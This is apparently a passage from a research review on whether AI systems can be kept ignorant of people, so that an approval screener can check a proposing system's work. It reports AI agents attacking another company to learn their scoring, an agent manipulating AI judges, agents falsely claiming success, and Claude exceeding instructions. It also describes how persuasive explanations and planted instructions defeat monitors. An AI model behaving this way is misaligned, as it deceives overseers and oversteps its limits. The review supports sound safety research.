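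Doing without neural networks is a further step away from human data. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot, which searches for short programs that explain a set of examples. It solved 13.33% of the tasks on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. People can read every step of its reasoning, so it resembles, on a small scale, the genie built from known algorithms. However, Case and Danger supplied it with hand-written pattern-matchers based on ideas about human core knowledge. Its score is far below those of leading general models, and Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

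Some well-funded developers are betting that learning from experience will scale much further. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that plans to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes it as an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer. The company was valued at $5 billion in September 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). The valuation shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the methods work where nobody can write down the rules.

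Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (the study of how systems learn from reward), goes further in principle. He argued in a July 2026 talk that true superintelligence has to be free of human preconceptions, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, a Chinese news report (胡, 2026). He wants an agent to learn as a baby does, from its own actions, observations and rewards. He conceded that nobody can yet build the design he proposes, and that artificial general intelligence might be five, ten or even twenty years away.

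Sutton's aim differs from Kumar and Garrabrant's, though the two are easy to confuse. He objects to building human knowledge into a system, but not to a system learning about people for itself. For example, he thinks an agent's model of the world should be able to answer whether taking a certain job would make one happy. An agent that could answer that for a member of the planning office would have a detailed human model, even if it had never read any human writing.

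## Removing knowledge about people from a trained model

The strongest general-purpose models learn about engineering, law and plain English from human text, and most developers would not want to give up that knowledge. Instead of training a system in a world without people, they could train a general model on ordinary text and try to make it ignorant of one subject. Researchers have tried this with medicine and with biology that could help someone build a weapon. None of the experiments below tested it on knowledge of people.

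### Filtering the training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. The simplest way to keep it ignorant of a subject is to leave documents about that subject out of the text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained two or more of those terms. Their strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A looser version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents judged harmless in the data for the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

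O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On other subjects, they did about as well as unfiltered models.

However, removing whole documents is wasteful. Suppose developers want to keep medical knowledge out of a model. A news report about the war in Syria may include a paragraph on a skin disease spread by sand flies, and dropping the report to avoid teaching the model that medicine would also remove everything else in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They aimed to remove medical knowledge and keep neighbouring subjects such as biology.

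To label the tokens, the researchers took an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, and found 600 features of its internal activity that responded to medical content. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them. Running a large model over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used that instead. They tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. In one, the model could still read them, but training did not teach it to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

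Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, measured how well each predicted medical text, and worked out how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. The largest model trained with placeholders had used about 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model would have needed. For filtering whole documents, the figure was only about 30 times. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

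The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. When they had to answer health questions in their own words, they often wrote nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject might also be hard to control when that subject comes up. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

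Rathi and Radford think refusal training worked because the model only had to recognise unfamiliar material. The filtered models were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. If the same held for knowledge of people, a proposing system could learn to pass every question about people to the planning office. But it might not be able to tell a harmless question about the width of tram doors from one about which reviewers are easily impressed.

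### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering is only as good as its labels, and it discards knowledge that another service may need. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a training method that addresses both problems. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a set of small adjustments that can change every parameter in the model. With gradient routing, developers choose which parameters each kind of example can adjust. They can reserve some parameters for an unwanted subject, then delete those parameters when training ends.

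In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's other main component. Training on articles labelled as biology could adjust only these reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles could adjust everything. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. The method reduced general performance about as much as a 5% cut in computing power would.

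Its main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved parts have begun to handle biology, unlabelled biology text mostly adjusts those parts too, and the knowledge disappears with them. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect by removing Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The fraction of the unlabelled Spanish that had in effect got through was

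965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Filtering would have let through all of the unlabelled Spanish. The fraction also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though models of this size are tiny by current standards.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each of four subjects its own removable module: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that is rare in ordinary training data. A single training run produced a model in which they could switch each subject on or off. It closely matched models trained separately on filtered data, at sizes of up to 5 billion parameters. When half the training data had no labels, the modules removed the subjects more thoroughly than filtering did. The model with modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the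 way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through.

Modules would suit a collection of services because one underlying model could act as the approval screener with a psychology module switched on and as the proposing system with it switched off. Roland and colleagues did not test what happens when developers later train such a model to follow instructions or satisfy human raters, but they warn that such training could erode the separation.

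A proposing system can also learn about people from rewards instead of text, as the robot claw did when it learned to block the camera. Cloud and colleagues tried gradient routing on learning from rewards, but only with a very small model in a grid of 25 squares. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends it to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Training changes only add-on components called adapters, some of which the researchers can remove. The monitors that identify unwanted behaviour in these experiments have systematic blind spots, as human reviewers do, so the experiments are more relevant to manipulation than tests with random labelling errors.

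### How quickly removed knowledge returns

The approach that takes the fewest resources is to train a model as usual and remove the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. A standard method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model further so that text on the unwanted subject produces internal activity close to a random pattern, while trying to leave the activity for other text unchanged. Unlearning can make a model fail tests on the subject, but much of the knowledge seems to remain.

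Shilov and colleagues showed this by retraining their models on biology. The RMU model caught up with an ordinary model after 13 million tokens of biology text. The gradient-routed model needed 92 million, about as many as models trained on filtered data. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap in their largest models, where undoing token filtering with placeholders took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU.

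Unlearned knowledge can return even if nobody tries to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, another method, which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen subjects. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed biology during 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about it.

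*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with repeated suppression during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made it worse at predicting that text. At about 1 billion parameters, the resulting model had to train on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict them as well as an unfiltered model did, compared with 0.10 million for a model trained with filtering alone. The ratio between these two amounts grew from 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest.

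These figures are hard to compare with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues reported, because the studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers, and a model may improve at this partly by learning their style. O'Brien and colleagues asked the model questions about specific facts. Still, 2 million tokens is only about the length of fifteen long novels, and a city's planning archive could easily contain that much.

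Relearning matters even if no attacker has access to the proposing system. Developers might train it further on old planning documents or the screener's verdicts, both of which contain information about people. Removing knowledge at the start would delay the return of a human model but not prevent it.

A system can also use knowledge that it did not learn in training if the prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about the removed biology. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no defence withstood retraining combined with a passage in the prompt. Likewise, a proposing system that had learned nothing about the planning office could use a memo about the office's reviewers as soon as it read one.

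### Whether knowledge of people is like medicine

Filtering works well for weapons-related biology but much less reliably for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its training documents. A model can learn general tendencies, such as writing abusively or going along with harmful requests, from almost any document because they require no precise knowledge.

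Some knowledge about people is of the first sort. The minutes of the planning office and a file on what each council member wants contain precise facts that few other documents repeat. Removing them could make a difference, since o3 succeeded far more often in the persuasion game described earlier when the researchers told it what its target knew and wanted. Textbooks on persuasion would also be fairly easy to remove, but a system might lose little persuasive ability without them, since ordinary factual argument worked better than psychological techniques in the political trials.

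Most knowledge about people is spread far more widely. A token filter could delete "was afraid" from the sentence "The inspector was afraid the pump would fail, so she ordered a second one", but the rest would still suggest that people pay to avoid risks. Similar hints appear in contracts, software comments and bridge manuals. A filter strict enough to remove them all would leave little besides tables and formulas.

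A model can also infer removed knowledge from what remains. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, showed this with a 135-million-parameter model in an invented medical world. They let the model read that a certain drug causes heart failure, since a patient might need to know, but removed every sentence that started from heart failure and named a drug that causes it. They also trained the model to refuse requests for ways to harm someone. When they wrote the first words of its reply, the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of such requests. After further training on harmless data, it did so for 43%. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both figures close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

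Planning records would allow the same kind of inference. Suppose a filter removes every statement that reviewers skip appendices, but the records still show that reviewers question costs on page 1 far more often than costs on page 90. A capable model could infer from this pattern that reviewers skip appendices.

Filtering might even make a system behave worse. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text. Before any later training in how to respond, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful requests under ordinary sampling. Some researchers think a model needs to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. However, the other models had also seen examples of refusals and explanations of why harmful content was harmful, which may account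 for the difference. The result is a reason to doubt that a system that has never read about deception would be honest, but it is not good evidence that such a system would be more deceptive.

### What breaks when reasoning about minds is disabled

If models kept their reasoning about other minds in a separate component, developers could switch it off without filtering the training data. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that matter most when a model answers questions about false beliefs. In one test, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the model must predict what someone who reads only the label will think is inside. The researchers set aside any of these parameters that were also important for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the value of each of the others they had found with an average.

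Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, made the models much worse at answering these questions. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. But the targeted changes also made the models worse at copying a sequence they had just read, and most of the models did worse on a general knowledge exam.

Wu and colleagues traced the damage to rotary position encoding, a common method for representing each token's position in a text. They found no comparable group of parameters in models without this method, and one of those models improved on the false-belief questions. The most likely explanation is that the changes damaged the models' ability to keep track of a text, which they need to follow who saw what and when. This fits the finding by Sahin and colleagues, described earlier, that mostly the same components track a person's outdated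 belief and an outdated copy of a Python list.

Reasoning about minds also overlaps with understanding what people mean, such as hearing "It's cold in here" as a request to close the window. Linguists call this skill pragmatics. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) compared 48 models on both skills and found a correlation of 0.68. A model's score on reasoning about minds predicted its pragmatics score better than a test of general language ability did. The researchers also found internal units that responded more to stories about mental states than to matched stories without them. Their experiments on these units gave what they call suggestive evidence that models use some of the same mechanisms for both skills.

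This overlap would be a serious problem for a proposing system that takes instructions in ordinary language. If the brief says that the mayor "would rather not" dig up the market square, an experienced planner treats that as close to a prohibition. A system without knowledge of pragmatics might treat it as a mild preference and put a tunnel entrance there. The city would therefore have to state every requirement formally, as it would for a system trained only on science and engineering.

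Disabling this reasoning might not stop manipulation either. In the persuasion game, o3 often persuaded people without trying to find out what they knew. A model could fail every false-belief test and still have learned that readers trust confident reports with plenty of figures.

Wu and Tsvilodub studied fully trained models, in which the skills may be hardest to separate. Modules might work better because they separate the skills from the start of training. But Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted ability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly. Developers could test this by building a module for text about mental states, removing it, and measuring what else the model loses.

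### What the remaining data reveal

*Leakage* occurs when knowledge about people reaches a system that its developers meant to keep free of it. A small amount of stray material can be enough to cause leakage. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and researchers could still get the model to produce basic French.

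Information about people can also leak when no document mentions them, as with the abstract puzzles that reveal something about their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant also mention work by Shah and colleagues on inferring people's preferences from the state of the world. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk around it.

A transit designer's technical data contain many clues of this kind. Handrail heights show how tall passengers are, and limits on braking force show how easily standing passengers fall. Noise limits show what residents complain about, and stricter limits after ten in the evening show when people sleep. Most of these facts help the system design a comfortable network but are little help in misleading the planning office.

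An archive of past designs that the office approved or rejected would be far more dangerous, even if it contained only maps and costs, because the system could learn from it which kinds of flaw reviewers miss. Developers therefore need to consider what each data source reveals about the reviewers, as well as about people in general.

### Hiding people from a model to make it honest

Paul Christiano considered a more specific use for ignorance in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). Suppose an AI system monitors a tunnel, and developers train it to answer questions, using an engineer's answers as the standard. The system could learn to report what its own model of the tunnel implies, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. Both give the same answers as long as the engineer is right. But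 if a sensor sticks and the engineer wrongly believes the tunnel is dry, only a system that reports its own conclusions will warn her.

Christiano worried that predicting the engineer's answers might be easier to learn than answering honestly. Hiding information about people might make those answers harder to predict. He looked at two ways a system could come to predict human answers.

One way a system could predict people is to reuse a human model it already has. This would be impossible if the system had no information about people, but Christiano thought some leakage was inevitable in practice, because human artefacts reveal which concepts people find natural. A policy that partly predicted people could exploit this information, while honest answering might gain nothing from it. He thought moderate leakage might be harmless, but it would still make him uncomfortable.

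The other way is to learn how people interpret observations. Each training example pairs sensor readings with a person's answer, so a large set of examples shows what people conclude from what they see. Hiding other information about people does not prevent this, because the training answers already contain enough.

Christiano's broader objection was that such a plan relies on "security through obscurity", a computer security term for protection that works only while an attacker doesn't know certain facts. The developers would have to keep a fixed set of facts hidden from a system that was becoming more capable. He preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people and its own training process well.

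He was more open to having other AI systems take part in training, so that the process would be too complex for the system being trained to predict. He compared this to keeping a key secret, and hiding the details of the process to keeping secret how a code works. A key is also easy to replace if someone discovers it, unlike the thinking habits of a planning office's reviewers.

Christiano said he might return to the idea of hiding information if other approaches failed. It would defeat some of his arguments for why it is hard to train systems to answer honestly. His objection is strongest for systems that learn from human answers, since every training example then carries information about people. It is weaker for a proposing system trained on simulated journey times and used for a limited period, though that system would still have to remain free of knowledge about people for as long as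 the city relied on it.

### Testing for ignorance

A reply to Christiano's post suggested looking at designs that forget a given fact no matter how often they encounter it. In such a design, a second system, the adversary, tries to extract the forbidden information from the first system's internal activity. Training then changes the first system until the adversary fails. A further reply explained why it would be hard to build a system that forgets about people.

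This works if the adversary has no other source for the information. Suppose developers roll a die and show the result to the first system. If an adversary that has not seen the die can name the result more than a sixth of the time, the first system's activity must contain that information. The developers can repeat the test with new rolls as often as they like.

Developers can't vary human nature in this way, because they can't retrain the system in a world where people are different. They could train the adversary to answer questions about people, but it might then learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the system. This risk is real, because Garg's word counts, described earlier, did about as well as the probes without using anything from inside a language model. Limiting the adversary's training time or computing power would reduce the risk, but a weak adversary might miss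 information that the system had stored in an obscure form.

A more practical test is to measure how quickly the system relearns. Developers could train it on questions about people, count how many examples it needed to reach a given score, and compare that with the count for a similar system known never to have learned about people. If the first needed 1,000 examples and the second needed 50,000, the first had probably kept a good deal of knowledge. The two systems must be equally good at everything else, since a more capable system learns any subject faster. Nobody has a general-purpose system that meets this requirement and has never learned about people.

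Developers could still test for leakage of particular facts by making those facts random. For example, the planning office could invent twenty reviewing habits, such as rejecting any map printed in green, and toss a coin to decide whether to adopt each one during a trial. An adversary with no other information about the tosses would then try to infer the results from the proposing system. By guessing, it would get about ten right and have only about a 0.02% chance of getting eighteen or more. A high score would be strong evidence that the system had learned about its reviewers. A low score would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because the adversary might have missed something, and the test can't detect information about people that the system contained before the trial.

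## Separating the approval screener from the systems it screens

The city's developers could build the approval screener and the proposing system as separate services and give only the screener knowledge of people. But designs and verdicts would still have to pass between the two services, and either kind of message could undo the separation.

### Drexler's case for boundaries

Drexler expects the inner workings of deep-learning systems to stay hard to read, so he looks for ways to control the systems through their inputs and outputs. Information that is absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will also be absent from its internal state and its outputs. A system can infer some of what it lacks, but only within limits. In Drexler's example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. If the route-planning and cost-estimating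 services both lack information about the reviewers, they cannot gain it by exchanging messages in a private code.

He similarly argues that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource, under pressure to save computing power, will not develop the same ability itself. A transit designer that can call a good structural calculator is under little pressure to learn structural mechanics. By the same reasoning, a proposing system that can query the screener about whether residents would accept a tram past the hospital is under less pressure to model residents itself.

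Calls to an outside service are also easy to record. Drexler suggests monitoring which services a system uses, so that a system for organising food production would trigger a warning if it called services for making neurotoxins. In the transit case, a log might record the proposing system submitting the same tunnel plan twenty times, with the cost on a different page each time.

The two arguments have opposite implications for how much the proposing system should learn about the screener's judgements. To keep out information about people, it should learn as little as possible. But it can rely on the screener only if the screener answers its questions, and every answer contains information about people. Limiting the answers does not resolve this conflict, because a system whose training rewards approval then has more to gain from learning to predict them.

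Drexler does not think most systems need such boundaries, because he relies mainly on a narrow task to make broad knowledge safe, as in his example of language translation. He expects developers to divide knowledge among specialised modules for efficiency, with soft and overlapping divisions. A module for translating chemistry textbooks, for example, would benefit from mathematics texts. On this view, the proposing system could read about people, provided its task remains turning a brief into a transit design.

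The two positions are compatible, since Drexler offers boundaries as one measure that developers could apply if experience shows a need. But his translation example is a poor guide to the transit case. Those translation systems learned from tens of millions of matching sentence pairs, and knowing a reader's weaknesses would have done little to help them match the reference translation. People will judge a proposing system's work, so it could use such knowledge whenever its training rewards approval. His forecast of soft divisions also implies that isolation would go against ordinary commercial practice, and that somebody would have to pay to keep useful knowledge out of the proposing system.

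### What verdicts give away

Knowledge can flow outward from the screener because its verdicts depend on what people like. Information theory puts a ceiling on how much. If a fraction p of designs pass, and the proposing system cannot predict which, an average verdict carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

When half the designs pass, a verdict can carry an average of 1 bit of information, the most possible for a yes-or-no answer. When 95% pass, most verdicts are unsurprising and the average falls to 0.29 bits. A thousand such verdicts carry at most about 290 bits, enough to store 36 characters of plain text. A training run with a million verdicts, evenly split between passes and rejections, could carry up to a million bits. That is 125 kilobytes, or roughly 20,000 words of text.

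These are upper limits, because some of the information is about tunnels that flood and hills too steep for trams, and the developers would be happy for the proposing system to learn that.

More detailed replies can reveal more information. Adding the option to refer a design to a person raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per reply, and a score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 300-letter written explanation could reveal as much as a thousand verdicts at the 95% pass rate.

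A rejection also reveals much more than the average. At that pass rate, a rejection carries 4.3 bits, while a pass carries only 0.07. A system that chooses what to submit can make its submissions more informative by sending pairs of designs that differ in one respect and are close to the line between acceptance and rejection. The pass rate would then drop towards 50%, which the planning office could notice.

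None of this gives much protection if the proposing system has already learned from human text. Suppose it has read descriptions of a thousand common weaknesses of committees, including the habit of skipping appendices. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify any one of them, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The 290 bits from a thousand ordinary verdicts could in principle identify 29. The system already knows what an appendix is and why a tired person skips one, so it only has to learn from the verdicts which of these weaknesses apply to this office.

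A system not trained on text about committees would have no such list to choose from. So a low bit count is most useful when the proposing system starts out knowing nothing about people, which is hard to achieve by filtering its training data.

The developers could also return no verdicts to the proposing system. The screener would send acceptable designs to the planning office and discard the rest, while the proposing system ran as a fixed program with no memory of earlier jobs. Drexler points out that digital systems allow a clean separation between performing a task and learning from it, and he lists restarting from a saved copy among the ways to control what a system retains. This arrangement closes the outward channel as long as nobody later uses the verdicts to train or select proposing systems.

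The drawback is that the proposing system would keep drawing routes through the cemetery. Planners could deal with the most common rejections by adding constraints, such as a map of places that no line may cross. The map would give the system some information about people, but the planners would have chosen that information.

A system may also look for information that its developers withhold. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had attacked another company, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

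### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Counting bits limits how much information the verdicts can carry but doesn't identify that information. A screener's verdict on a street map might reflect something about the screener that is unrelated to streets. Research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data, suggests that this can happen.

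In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love some animal and have it write lists of numbers. They then train a "student" copy of the same model on the lists. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used about 25,800 lists from a teacher told to love cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when researchers trained all of its parameters, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small adapter.

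They had expected the opposite, because a small adapter limits how far training can change a model. But they found that other ways of limiting the change also strengthened the transfer, as did adding more lists. Adapters are a cheap way to turn one large model into many specialised services, so a collection of services built this way might be especially susceptible to the effect.

A screener can pass a trait to the system it screens just by choosing among that system's outputs. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write five lists of numbers for each prompt. They told a judge, another copy of the same model, to love a particular animal. They then picked the list whose probability this instruction raised most and the list it raised least, and trained the student to prefer the first to the second. Each pair conveyed a single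 bit, whereas a list written by a biased teacher can convey hundreds. The student's preference for the judge's animal still rose, and it fell when the researchers swapped the labels. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas.

That method compares the judge with and without its instruction, which isolates the bias more cleanly than real training would. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's whole score instead, which was the probability the judge assigned to a student's text. Their students wrote invented words or decimal numbers in groups of eight, and a standard training method rewarded the highest-scoring ones in each group. To isolate the effect of the judge's animal, they compared each run with a matched run whose judge favored a different animal.

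Kim and Choi tested 46 combinations of student, judge, text type and animals, and 17 showed transfer at their stricter statistical threshold. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed. Replacing the scores with simple rankings made no detectable difference in the two combinations where they tried it, so giving a proposing system coarser scores might not help.

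Part of the mechanism is known. Judges that favored a certain animal gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with its name, and to numbers of a particular size. No reader would notice the difference in a single score, but training adds up many such differences.

The effects were small, however. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%. The names in the students' answers changed detectably in only two combinations, and the evidence for those is weak. The students were also small models, with fewer than two billion parameters. When Kim and Choi gave the judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, transfer appeared in seven of twelve combinations and changed the students' answers in four. In two of the seven, the student moved away from the judge's preference.

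This transfer depends heavily on which models serve as judge and student. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination when the judges came from a different model family. These judges' scores still reflected their animal, but they favoured different texts, which did not push the student in the same direction. The same was true of larger judges, including one from the student's own family.

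Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a teacher model's bias transfers more strongly to a student model when the two share an origin, but that a shared origin is not essential. They trained many small students on numbers generated by teachers biased toward an animal, and counted how often a student preferred that animal more than every comparison student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and the typical increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, it happened in 14% of runs, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

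Two models adapted from the same model share an origin, even if they were trained differently. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examined two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. The pattern of internal activity that represented a trait in one version also helped to predict number lists that the other version wrote under the influence of that trait. It helped less than the other version's own pattern did, and patterns from a different model family did not help at all.

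These results are a reason not to use removable modules to run both services on one underlying model. The two services would share nearly all their parameters, and that is when traits pass between models most easily. A proposing system trained from scratch on technical data would be much safer in this respect.

But in these experiments the student picked up a judge's tastes, and none of them tested whether it can also acquire the judge's knowledge. A slight preference for elephants is much simpler than a model of how the planning office reads reports. There is so far no evidence that a screener's understanding of its reviewers could reach a proposing system through verdicts unrelated to them. The more immediate danger is that the proposing system could learn which reports the reviewers like directly from verdicts on reports.

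### How easily proposals sway an AI judge

The designs can also influence the screener. If a confident report would sway the planning office, a screener that predicts approval perfectly should reflect that in its prediction. This is a problem when the report affects the screener's prediction more than it would affect the office's decision, or when the city wants the screener to predict what people would think after careful study.

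*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 14 AI models that judged answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans. For each image, question and answer, only the accompanying explanation varied.

| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
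| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges were poor at the task even without explanations, and explanations made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the change. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it still accepted that answer more than a third of the time after seeing a plausible explanation. Generic text that did not support the answer had no such effect. Asking the judges to be careful, or to solve the problem themselves first, helped only some of them.

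The table's last row matters most for the isolated design. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, and on average these worked no better than a plain justification. A proposing system would therefore not need to know any psychology to get bad designs past screeners like those tested. It would only need to write a coherent case for each design, and withholding human models does little to prevent that.

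Stronger judges may resist persuasion better. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when explanations were present, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions. Judges may also be harder to persuade about mathematics than about images. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive language led all 14 judges to inflate their scores for incorrect solutions, but GPT-4o, the most resistant, raised its scores by at most 4.2%.

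The effect can be large when a judge reads an agent's account of its own work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared two web-browsing agents on 50 tasks such as booking and shopping. The agents had almost the same true success rate, but one had instructions to reason in a confident, manipulative style. Two AI judges overestimated that agent's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points. The instructions may also have changed what the agent did, so its style may not explain the whole gap.

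Hiding the agent's words does not always solve the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell when an agent had wrongly reported success. On customer-service tasks, no combination of judge and instructions achieved an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges also failed on a set of tasks where the agents wrote no closing message. They took a long, complicated series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished the job, whether or not any action had changed anything. A screener with the same weakness might give too much weight to 400 pages of simulation results.

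Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found no detectable effect from showing judges a coding agent's final message. The test was randomised, so it is better evidence about final messages than the comparison of the two web-browsing agents. But Li also found that a fixed judge accepted more failed programs as the agents that wrote them became more capable. The data came from 35 public sets of attempts to repair real software faults, and the pattern recurred with a different family of agents. A likely explanation is that more capable agents' failures look more like successes.

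The same could happen with transit designs, even if the proposing system learned nothing about people. As the system got better at engineering, its bad designs would contain fewer obvious mistakes, and the screener would miss more of those designs. Past measurements of the screener's reliability would be misleading. When Li used a judge's error rates on an older agent to correct its assessment of a newer one, the average error in the comparison grew from 3.8 percentage points to 19.5. Each time the city upgraded its proposing system, people would have to check a new sample of designs to remeasure the screener's reliability.

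### Approval classifiers already in use

Two companies have published details of how they use AI models to approve an agent's actions in place of its user. These models check computer commands rather than city plans, but their developers faced the same choice about what the model should see.

Anthropic's check for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the commands Claude tries to run. Anthropic removes everything else Claude writes so that Claude cannot cause a bad decision, for instance by asserting that the user approved a deletion earlier. It also removes the contents of files and web pages Claude has read, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the check examines what the script would do.

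Anthropic also tried giving the check Claude's messages and the results of its commands, but this made it worse at catching cases where Claude exceeded its instructions. Giving it only the commands let the fewest dangerous actions through, but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Without the results, however, if Claude tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the check cannot determine whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up.

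The check works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The combined stages missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

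In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. So even in this narrow setting, the hardest part was working out what a person had agreed to, which is close to what an approval predictor has to do. Anthropic reports that rewording the check's instructions did not fix the problem without unacceptable trade-offs.

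After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with artificial cases, Anthropic improved it by adding factual context, such as whether an upload's destination was public or private. The check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. A transit screener could likewise ignore the proposing system's written case and receive the route, the budget and the hospital's shift times from sources that the proposing system does not control.

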